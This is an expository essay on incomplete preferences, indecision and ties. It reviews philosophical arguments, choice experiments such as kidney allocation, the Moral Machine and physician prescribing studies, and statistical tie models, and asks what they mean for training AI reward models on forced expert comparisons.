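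The chaining argument resembles an old paradox in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument relies on the same kind of vagueness in the phrase "is comparable with". Each step may seem to preserve comparability even as it gradually disappears along the chain. This objection is serious because, without the chaining argument, the treatments could equally be incomparable.

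Parity does suggest a different way to think about the choice. Chang describes two things on a par as differing by some amount, with the difference favoring neither. Chang also thinks that people who face such a choice can give themselves a new reason for one option by committing to it. A patient might commit to an active, independent life and choose the drug on that basis. But a small improvement has no more effect on options on a par than on incomparable ones, so a record of which pairs an expert could rank doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability.

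### Utility without completeness

Decision theorists can describe a person who doesn't rank two options without settling why the options have no ranking. Ordinary utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered cases where a person can neither state a preference nor call two options equal, and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

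The key idea is to replace one utility function with a set of them that must agree. If U is the set, then

p is at least as good as q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

When the outcomes are uncertain, each option's average utility replaces u(p) and u(q). One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated, but his 1964 correction showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the ranking. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, a person who satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness always has a set of utility functions that defines their ranking.

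The two columns of the table above can serve as two utility functions. The operation scores 11 and the drug 10 if an independent year is worth 2 points, but the drug scores 20 and the operation 17 if it is worth 4. The functions rank the treatments in opposite orders, so the person prefers neither. Both functions rank the improved operation above the original one, but they still rank the improved operation and the drug in opposite orders. All three premises of the small-improvement argument therefore hold when "prefers" replaces "better".

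Indifference requires both functions to give the two treatments equal scores, which is a much stricter condition. Suppose the operation gives x independent years out of eight. It scores 8 + x on one function and 8 + 3x on the other, while the drug scores 10 and 20. The drug scores higher on both functions if x is below 2, and the operation does if x is above 4. Between 2 and 4 the functions disagree, so the person has no ranking. No value of x makes the treatments tie on both functions. A reward model can't represent the absence of a ranking, because it gives each reply a single score, and two single scores are always either ranked or equal.

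A person may also be unable to rank two options because they are unsure of the probabilities. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, the person has one utility function but several probability estimates, and prefers an option only if it has higher expected utility under every estimate. A physician who thinks an operation's success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80% might be unable to rank it against the alternative for this reason. Better data would help that physician, but not one who knows the success rate and can't weigh independence against length of life.

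The next problem is to tell indifference from indecisiveness by observing what people choose. If preferences are complete, then choosing x over y shows that the person finds x at least as good. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that this inference is more complicated without completeness. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices from more than one menu may still reveal the difference.

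*A Madness to Her Method* (2010), a blog post about their paper, describes one of its examples. Mrs. Watson has to pick one item for two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x and the other ranks them x, y, z. If only x and z are on offer, Mrs. Watson might pick either, because the children disagree about them. But both children prefer y to z, so if all three are on offer, she might pick x or y but has no reason to pick z.

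If Mrs. Watson were indifferent between x and z, she would be willing to take z whenever she was willing to take x, so indifference would not produce this pattern. The weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard axiom of rational choice, includes that requirement, and Eliaz and Ok relax the axiom to allow for people like her. The medical case has the same structure, with x as the drug, z as the operation and y as the improved operation.

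Researchers can see the pattern only if they know every item a person would be willing to take. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 participants choose as many gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. Anyone who chose every card on the menu that counted for payment received one of them at random. Participants chose both cards on 16% of two-card menus. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximizing a utility function, and 83% of these people had at least one tie between different cards. Gerasimou interprets choosing everything on a menu as indifference, but a person who can't rank two cards might also choose both. Researchers need menus like Mrs. Watson's to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank.

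### The money pump

Incomplete preferences seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the patient has a place on the list for the improved operation. The clinic offers to exchange it for the drug, and the patient, who ranks neither above the other, agrees. The next day the clinic offers to exchange the drug for the original operation, and the patient agrees again. The patient has lost three months of independence through two exchanges that each seemed acceptable. If the patient would pay to get the improved operation back, the clinic can take the money and start over, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

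The main reply is that incomplete preferences permit these exchanges but don't require them. Someone with circular preferences wants each exchange, while this patient merely doesn't object. The patient can therefore follow a rule of never accepting something worse than an option already given up. Under that rule, the patient may take the drug but must then refuse the original operation.

The rule makes what a patient may choose now depend on what they chose before. This patient may not exchange the drug for the original operation, but another patient with the same two options may, if they were never offered the improved operation. Broome doubts that an earlier choice binds a person in this way. In a version of an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student decides to stay with his mother instead of taking a fairly safe route to join the Free French, and the next day leaves by a more dangerous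 route. It seems perfectly permissible to Broome for the student to regret the first decision and try to reverse it.

Broome argues that vagueness better explains what went wrong. The patient lost by giving up the improved operation for the drug if an independent year is worth less than about 2.7 points, and lost by giving up the drug for the original operation if it is worth more than 2.5. At least one of these conditions holds whatever the value, so the patient definitely made a mistake, even if there is no fact about which exchange it was. Someone who thinks the drug is truly incomparable with both operations has to say that each exchange was fine and only the result was bad. This is an advantage for Broome's view, though a patient who follows the rule never gets into this situation.

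The objection has less force against experts who evaluate AI outputs, because they don't trade one answer for another. Their equivalent problem is inconsistent data. If they have to choose every time, they may pick the drug over the improved operation, the original operation over the drug, and the improved operation over the original, a cycle that no single set of scores can reproduce.

### Looking for incomplete preferences in the laboratory

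Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online to compare gambles. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. Participants compared each of these two gambles with 24 others and with itself. They made all the comparisons in two rounds, in random order. In one round they had to choose, and in the other they could also say that they ranked the gambles "exactly the same" or that they didn't know how they ranked them.

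To make the extra answers matter, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from this round and then choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any pair marked "don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to report the preferences they had and no reason to guess.

Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Participants also distinguished not knowing from indifference. When both gambles were identical, 93% called them the same and under 1% said they didn't know. Gambles that people couldn't rank tended to differ more than gambles they found equal. In comparisons with the $14-or-$2 gamble, the average distance between the two sets of payoffs was 9.2 for pairs people couldn't rank and 6.0 for pairs they found equal. This fits the idea that large trade-offs between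 different advantages are hard to make.

Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. Among new participants who were told the exact probability, 37% did so. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people's attitudes to risk, more than their beliefs, were imprecise. Their data can't show whether a participant had no settled attitude or had one and couldn't identify it.

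Ignorance can also produce this answer. In another version, 200 people compared two gambles. Both paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb, and they paid different, undisclosed amounts if it was. 36% of people said they didn't know. Unless the researcher controls what people know, a "don't know" answer can mean that they lack either facts or a preference.

Participants were less consistent in the round of forced choices. When they had stated a clear preference in the other round, they chose the opposite 14% of the time. These reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. If every reversal is a sign of incomplete preferences, 98% of participants had them. That reading is generous, since people also change their answers by mistake or when two gambles are nearly equal. Nielsen and Rigotti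 acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart.

Forced choices also violated transitivity more often than the strict preferences in the other round, in 4.0% of cases compared with 1.7%. Counting stated ties as well raises the second figure to 3.3%. Nielsen and Rigotti see their results as fairly encouraging for forced choice in simple decisions, because people could rank the great majority of pairs. They expect more trouble with complex options, which make up most of what experts are asked to judge.

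In other experiments, the share of people who express doubt varies widely with how they can express it. Nielsen and Rigotti cite results ranging from about 10% of participants, when saying "I do not know" meant that the experimenter chose for them, to 87%, when they could mark any row in a list of choices as unsure. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people put off choosing between headsets for a small cost, and 35% did so at least once. When the behavior of those who deferred didn't fit standard rational choice, a model with incomplete preferences usually explained it better.

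It is also possible that people have complete preferences of an unusual kind. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), ran experiments to test this. In the first, about half of the participants made choices that conflicted with models combining complete preferences with a standard axiom, certainty independence, under which mixing two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which is preferred. Either assumption could have been at fault, so a second experiment compared models without the axiom to models without completeness. About half of the participants made choices consistent with a version of Bewley's model, and the researchers ruled out mistakes and distorted probabilities as explanations. This is stronger evidence of incomplete preferences than a "don't know" button provides, because it comes from a pattern of choices that the rival models don't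 predict.

### Improve one option and ask again

Anyone can also use the small-improvement argument as a test when an expert says that neither option is better. The questioner improves one option slightly and asks again. The original two were equally good or close to it if the expert now prefers the improved option, but not if the expert still says that neither is better.

The expert should first confirm that the change is an improvement by comparing the new version with the old. Otherwise, a second answer of "neither" may only mean that the change was too small to notice or that the expert doesn't value it. Improving the other option in a separate question also helps. A physician who slightly favored the drug might not switch to an improved operation, but would readily choose an improved drug. There is good evidence of something other than a near tie only when neither improvement produces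 a preference.

A researcher can also find out how wide the zone of indecision is by raising the improvement in steps. In the example with two utility functions, three more months of independence change nothing, but anything over a year makes the operation better on both. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment allowed such a test, because some of their gambles paid more than others whatever the word turned out to be. They checked whether people preferred the better gambles, and about 80% or more of the preferences did favor them. But they counted only strict preferences, which leaves out the people who still couldn't choose after the improvement.

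Forced choices from many experts can give some evidence of whether they are indifferent between two options or find them incomparable. If all the experts were indifferent and choosing at random, nearly all should pick the improved option once one is improved, whereas if they all found the options incomparable, the split should barely change. The split would also barely change if the experts were trying to judge a small difference and often got it wrong, so the test works best when they can answer "neither".

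An expert who still can't choose should say what further information would help. If a physician wants to know how much the patient minds being in care, she is missing a fact, and the developer can ask her again once the patient has supplied it. If she says that nothing more would help, she may find the treatments incomparable or on a par, or she may think that "better" has no definite meaning in this case. Improving the operation further won't show which of these is true, but her answers have already given the developer good reason not to record a tie.

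## What undecided people answer when they must choose

A physician who can't rank two treatments still has to pick one if the screen offers only A and B. Saravanan and colleagues' main calculations depend on the convenient assumption that such a person chooses at random, with equal odds. Undecided answers would then pull results toward an even split, but they could make the less popular option win only by chance, and a developer could reduce that risk by collecting more answers.

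Testing the assumption takes two similar groups of people who answer the same questions, only one of which may decline to choose.

### An experiment with a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, ran such an experiment with lay people in the United States, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined two patients who both needed a kidney when only one kidney was available. They saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinking habits before diagnosis, and they knew that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin".

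Both groups answered the same 15 questions, and on each one the same patient, here called the majority patient, got more votes in both groups. The group that could choose a coin flip cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for the other patients and 275 for a flip. The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for the others.

| Treatment of the coin flips | Calculation | Majority patients' share |
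|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 581 / 655 | 88.7% |
| Count each as half a vote for each patient | 718.5 / 930 | 77.3% |
| Don't offer them (the forced group) | 751 / 900 | 83.4% |

If undecided people chose either option with equal probability when forced, the forced group's result should have been near 77%. If they chose in the same proportions as people who had made up their minds, it should have been near 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both predictions. So a researcher who has only forced answers can't treat those from undecided people as random noise, and a researcher who offers a coin-flip option can't reproduce the forced result by dropping the coin-flip answers or splitting them evenly between the two options.

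If the same share of answers was undecided in both groups, about 30%, then undecided people who were forced to choose would have picked the majority patient roughly 71% of the time. Firm votes for majority patients would make up 62.5 points of the forced group's 83.4%, and undecided people would account for the other 21 points.

That average combines questions with very different results. On the tenth question, 35 of the 62 people with a coin chose to flip it, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. If undecided people had picked at random when forced to choose, about 38 of the 60 people who had to choose would have picked the more popular patient, but 54 did. On the first question, the undecided people may have leaned slightly toward the less popular patient, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

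A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced votes on the tenth question would score the two patients 2.2 points apart. The gap is under 0.6 if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Most of the people who could decline to choose did so, even though the forced votes look like near-consensus.

The same patient had more support on all 15 questions whether or not people could choose a coin flip, so forced choice is adequate for someone who only needs to know which patient that is. But on the tenth question, a policy based on the forced votes would always give the kidney to the patient with more votes, even though most people who could choose a coin flip did.

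Researchers have turned answers like these into priorities for an algorithm. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) had 289 lay people choose between every pair of eight patient profiles, with no option to decline. They converted the choices into weights that break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients trade willing but incompatible donors. The exact weights mattered little as long as they ranked the profiles in the same order, which limits the harm from exaggerated preferences. But the weights significantly changed some patients' chances of a transplant compared with no prioritization. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept and say that real use would need medical experts and other stakeholders.

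### What people use instead of a coin

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people forced to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but that most would rather flip a coin if they can. One drink a week seems too little to decide who lives, but because it is the only difference, everyone who looks for a reason to choose finds the same one and picks the same patient.

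When patients differ in several ways, people may choose between them for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 lay people in the United States about choices between kidney patients. In one comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by the years gained and chose B. Another thought that the good and bad points canceled out and chose A, who had waited longer. Overall, 12 of the 20 participants chose A.

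Eight participants settled at least one hard case by a single prominent feature. Four others gave each patient points. Neither method is random, so a person who uses the same one again will give the same answer. Researchers who ask twice to find settled preferences, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, could therefore mistake a habit of breaking ties for a settled view.

Other participants' views were less stable. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should count. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started to use them as a sign of quality of life. Four said they needed more information, which might have changed their answers. One chose patient A but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice would record that answer the same way as a confident one.

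Twenty interviews can't show how common each habit is, and people don't always know why they chose something. Keswani and colleagues also picked two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Still, the interviews plausibly explain how people who can't decide might lean heavily one way.

### Five explanations of indecision

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why people choose the coin. They gave each lay participant 40 random pairs of patients. After attention checks, 132 people remained in each of two groups, one that could choose the coin and one that could not.

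The researchers turned five explanations into formulas. In each, a person places a value u on each patient, based on age, drinking and dependents, and has a personal threshold λ. Each formula gives one score to choosing patient i over patient j and another to flipping the coin.

| Explanation | When the person flips | Score for choosing i | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar | The values differ by less than λ | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
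| Too different | The values differ by more than λ | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × (size of the difference) − λ |
| Both bad | Both values are below λ | u(i) | λ |
| Both good | Both values are above λ | u(i) | 2 × (the lower value) − λ |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature by at least λ | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

The middle column describes a person who always gives the answer with the highest score. The models allow for some randomness, so each answer's probability is proportional to exp(score). Suppose a person values two patients at 3 and 2, has a threshold of 1.5, and flips a coin when patients are too similar. The scores are 1 for the first patient, −1 for the second and 1.5 for the coin. The person flips the coin 59% of the time, chooses the first patient 36% of the time and chooses the second 5% of the time.

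If that person has to choose, they can replace a flip in two ways under the models. They may consult their leanings again until they arrive at a patient, in which case they pick the first one 88% of the time. Or they may choose at random, which lowers the first patient's total to 66%. They may also mix the two. Consulting again is the individual version of dropping the flips, and choosing at random is the individual version of splitting them in half. The forced group in the first study fell between the two.

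The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They left out 26 people who never used the coin. For comparison, they tried a standard logit model, random guessing and a small neural network.

| Model | People it fit best, with a coin (of 106) | People it fit best, forced (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 26 |
| Too different | 11 | 31 |
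| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation was clearly best for the 106 people who used the coin. Only 29 were best explained by the familiar idea that people decline to choose because the options are nearly equal, and 22 others by the idea that both patients seemed deserving. A developer who records every abstention as a tie would therefore misread many of them.

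None of the models predicted individuals very well. In the group with a coin, the "both good" model had the best typical fit, giving people's actual answers a probability of about 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The neural network fit some people best but did slightly worse than guessing for the typical person, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it.

The forced answers are even weaker evidence of why people were undecided. "Too similar" and "too different" are opposite explanations, yet the two models had the same typical fit to the forced answers. Both fit better than the standard logit, which McElfresh and colleagues take as evidence that indecision affects forced choices too, but the formulas suggest a simpler reason. The researchers limited how much weight any feature could have, and these two models count the difference between the patients twice,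 once in each patient's score. They can therefore represent firmer preferences than the logit can. The "both good" and "both bad" models lack this advantage and fit the forced answers no better than the logit did.

The poor result for conflict is also less decisive than it looks. This version of conflict assumes that people hesitate unless one patient is better on every feature, and few people are likely to be that strict. Someone might feel torn only when two important features favor different patients.

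### When the third option is equal treatment

A person who asks for a coin flip may have firmly decided that drinking habits shouldn't affect who gets a kidney and that a lottery is the fair way to choose. None of the five formulas covers this possibility, but a dispute about self-driving cars shows how much it can matter.

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save everyone. Its researchers inferred preferences that included saving the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences, because participants could not answer that the car should ignore such features.

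They put simpler questions to 2,352 lay people in the United States and Britain. Some had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Others could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

Mental coin flips are very unlikely to explain these figures. If the two groups held the same views, and everyone in the forced group who wanted equal treatment had flipped a fair coin, between 49% and 51% would have saved women. For the figure to reach 87.7%, at least 87% of the people who wanted equal treatment must have saved women when forced. These people had a view about what a car should do, but the question didn't offer equal treatment as an answer. As a result, their forced choices look like strong support for a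 policy that almost nobody wanted.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend the Moral Machine's method by pointing out that each scenario varied at least two features. People who thought a car should ignore gender could choose by another feature, which Bigman and Gray's forced question about men and women did not allow. If they all chose that way, the data would show no preference about gender, and the preference for women in the Moral Machine data was in fact weak.

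Awad and colleagues also object to the wording, because the first two answers have the car "kill" someone, while the third refers only to treating lives equally. In a second study of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third answer to mention killing. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

After making their choices, 585,531 Moral Machine users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, although the same users' choices had favored people of high status. For age, most users still favored the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted equal treatment.

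The sliders started from an estimate of each user's earlier preferences, which may have kept some answers close to the forced choices. But Bigman and Gray's wording may have pushed answers toward equality. So both methods suggest that forced choices misrepresented people's views about status, but what people thought about age remains uncertain.

### Physicians offered a second drug

All of these participants were lay people. Experts might cope better with hard choices because they know more and make such decisions for a living. The best-known evidence that they can struggle too is *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995). Redelmeier and Shafir mailed family physicians in Ontario a scenario about a patient with osteoarthritis, and 287 replied. Some were offered one drug to prescribe, and 72% prescribed it. Others were offered that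 drug and a second one, and only 53% prescribed either.

The share of physicians who prescribed nothing rose from 28% to 47% when a second drug was available. This is odd, because a physician who thinks the first drug is better than nothing might switch to the second, but shouldn't switch to prescribing nothing. The study found similar discrepancies among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons considering carotid artery surgery, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament considering hospital closures.

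The usual explanation is choice conflict, an idea from Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 paper *Choice under Conflict*. As McElfresh and colleagues summarize it, people have trouble deciding when neither option is better in every way. Suppose one drug relieves more pain and the other is easier on the stomach. If only the first drug is available, the physician just has to decide whether to treat. If both are available, the physician has reason to regret giving up either one, and can avoid the problem by not prescribing. If the second drug were worse in every way, there would be no conflict and no reason for fewer prescriptions.

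On this account, a patient who answers "no drug" may think neither drug is worth taking, or may be happy with either but unable to choose between them.

However, later studies of physicians have not confirmed the original finding. Roswarski's *Human decision-making in medicine* repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomized trial published in 2025 by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, found the opposite effect. It gave 402 American primary care physicians two scenarios, each with an existing plan and either one alternative or several. The physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they had one and in 62% when they had more. In the updated osteoarthritis scenario, the figures were 57.5% and 67.8%.

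This is good evidence against the idea that physicians generally become indecisive when they have more options. It is weaker evidence against choice conflict, because Altinger and colleagues deliberately made the alternatives similar. All were anti-inflammatory drugs with comparable risks and benefits, so physicians faced few difficult trade-offs. The researchers suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs and taken the larger group as a hint about what to prescribe.

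Redelmeier and Shafir wrote that the psychological factors were "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to the Stanford University News Service. They noted that many cases are straightforward and that physicians can consult colleagues, patients and the literature. A physician working alone to compare AI replies may have none of that help.

These experiments don't show how experts answer a forced choice, because every physician could stay with the existing plan or prescribe nothing. The strong evidence that forced answers are biased comes from lay people. McElfresh and colleagues' first study would be easy to repeat with physicians, giving half of them an extra button and comparing the two groups' answers.

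### Answers without a prior preference

So far, the undecided people at least had views about the features in front of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the judgments used to train language models don't express a preference that existed before the question. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
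- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects something the person values, though it may not be fully formed.

The argument draws on older research about surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments found that people may pick one option in a direct choice but rate the other higher. The researchers reason that if answers depend this much on how and when someone asks, developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

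Their evidence comes from two datasets in which lay annotators gave ratings from 0 to 100. In one dataset, they found 44 cases where an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, possibly because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

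The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they don't show how many training labels lack a preference behind them. The person who rated the greeting may also have been sure it was fine but not known what number "fine" should get. Asked to compare it with a rude greeting, that person might have given the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between two concrete replies when one is clearly better. They worry mainly about questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

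A Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers, so defenders of current methods can argue that someone who prefers reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it makes sense. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the person is weighing real considerations that change from one occasion to the next. But they say the same 75% could come from the order of the replies or the wording of the question, and that a model shouldn't learn from those effects.

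The errors may not average out, either. In the second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also doesn't show that removing the least consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

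A physician who has never compared two explanations of a colonoscopy may still construct a sound preference while reading them. The value of that preference depends on whether they would form the same one if the explanations appeared in the other order, or if they had another five minutes. In the kidney example with one extra drink, people agreed strongly when they had to choose, but the agreement mostly disappeared when they could flip a coin. High agreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that they had a preference to begin with.

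### Language models rarely use the coin

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers, so it also matters whether a model will decline to choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the kidney questions to several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose to flip a coin far less often than people did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the coin flip most often, was well below the human rate.

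The researchers tried other wordings for the third option, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These affected a few models somewhat, but every model still rarely declined. The models' answers also varied less than people's when they had to choose. Across 14 forced questions, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models compared on this measure did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

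Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on the lay answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second study. With the coin available, training raised the share of people's answers that the best model predicted from 45% to 66%, about as well as a simple decision tree. The models also started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

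Newer models may do better. But if a developer replaces undecided people with a model like these, adding a third button won't recover the missing answers. Even a model that has learned to use the button may not use it when a person would.

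## Letting experts say that they cannot choose

A developer who adds an "I can't choose" button learns how many experts would rather not pick. But the formula that trains a reward model has no place for a third answer, so many developers discard these responses. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe this practice as common but wasteful, because the discarded judgments are expensive to collect and may still be useful.

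### Two formulas for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive a very small difference and will call it a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, r(A) − r(B), and η is the smallest difference the judge can perceive, then

P(A preferred) = σ(d − η)
P(B preferred) = σ(−d − η)

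and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With η at 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property that Rao and Kupper's formula loses: that the odds of A winning rather than B depend only on the two scores. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Writing a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)),

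P(A preferred) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))
P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)).

The model has only one extra parameter, ν, which sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that the right value differs between applications.

Chen and colleagues chose the constants so that two equally good options tie half the time, which requires η = 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and ν = 1. With those values, two replies that score 2 and 1 give these results:

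| Model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | A's share once ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | none | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 81.3% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 73.1% |

The last column shows when a developer can safely drop ties. If Davidson's model is right, the remaining answers still imply a score difference of 1. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model separates whether there is a tie from which side wins, while Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping the ties inflates the difference to 1.47.

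By contrast, counting each tie as half a vote for each side shrinks the difference to 0.77 under Rao and Kupper's model and to 0.5 under Davidson's. The order of the options may still be right. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if judges compare every pair equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie.

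Chen and colleagues built both formulas into Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that needs no separate reward model, so that it could learn from ties. In the new versions, a clear win still pushes the two replies' scores apart, and a tie pulls them together. Adding tied pairs to the ordinary method made its translations and summaries worse, but adding them to the new versions did not.

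However, no person had called any of these pairs a tie. For the translation task, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and picked the two whose scores on an automatic quality measure were closest. The experiment therefore supports using tie formulas for replies of nearly equal quality, but it didn't include hard choices between replies with different strengths.

### Why these formulas don't fit conflict

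In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the scores and a constant that is the same for every pair. Two replies that differ by one comma can have equal scores, and so can a thorough reply and an easily understood one. The models then predict the same chance of a tie for both pairs, even if the expert finds the first choice trivial and the second very difficult.

A threshold might keep a small improvement from breaking a tie, but the same threshold has to work for every comparison the expert makes. In the earlier example of a patient choosing between a drug and an operation, the physician couldn't rank the drug against any operation that gave between two and four years of independence. Seven possible operations lie inside that range at three-month steps, and the physician can rank any two of them against each other because more independence is better.

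If we ignore random error, Rao and Kupper's model can't reproduce these answers. The physician can tell neighboring operations apart, so their scores must differ by at least η. The drug ties with all seven, so its score must be less than η away from each of theirs. At most two of the seven operations can meet both conditions.

Developers can loosen the model by giving each pair its own threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The original tie models had errors of more than 10% in fitting ties. Building each pair's threshold from separate contributions by the two chatbots cut that error about a hundredfold, so how often two chatbots tie depends on more than the gap between their scores. But a larger threshold doesn't show whether people found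 the answers equally good or hard to compare. The method also relies on many votes about the same two chatbots, whereas a physician may see a particular pair of replies only once.

Recording a conflict as a tie also causes a problem in training, because it pulls the two replies' scores together as though the physician had judged them equally good.

### Separating low stakes from conflict

Flanigan and Si represent the difference by adding up the reasons for each option separately. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. Let E(A) be the total weighted advantage of A on the priorities that favor it, and E(B) the same for B. Then

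stakes = E(A) + E(B)
lead = |E(A) − E(B)|.

If the stakes fall below one threshold, nothing important depends on the choice. If the stakes are high enough but the lead is less than a set fraction of them, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a preference. With both thresholds at 0.25, three pairs of replies might look like this:

| Pair of replies | E(A) | E(B) | Stakes | Lead | State |
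|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ by one word | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Low stakes |
| A much more thorough, B much clearer | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| A much more thorough, B slightly clearer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A preferred |

The first two pairs have the same lead, so a model that uses only the difference between two scores can't distinguish them. Flanigan and Si use the example of a runaway trolley. It matters little whether the trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers may be unable to endorse either answer.

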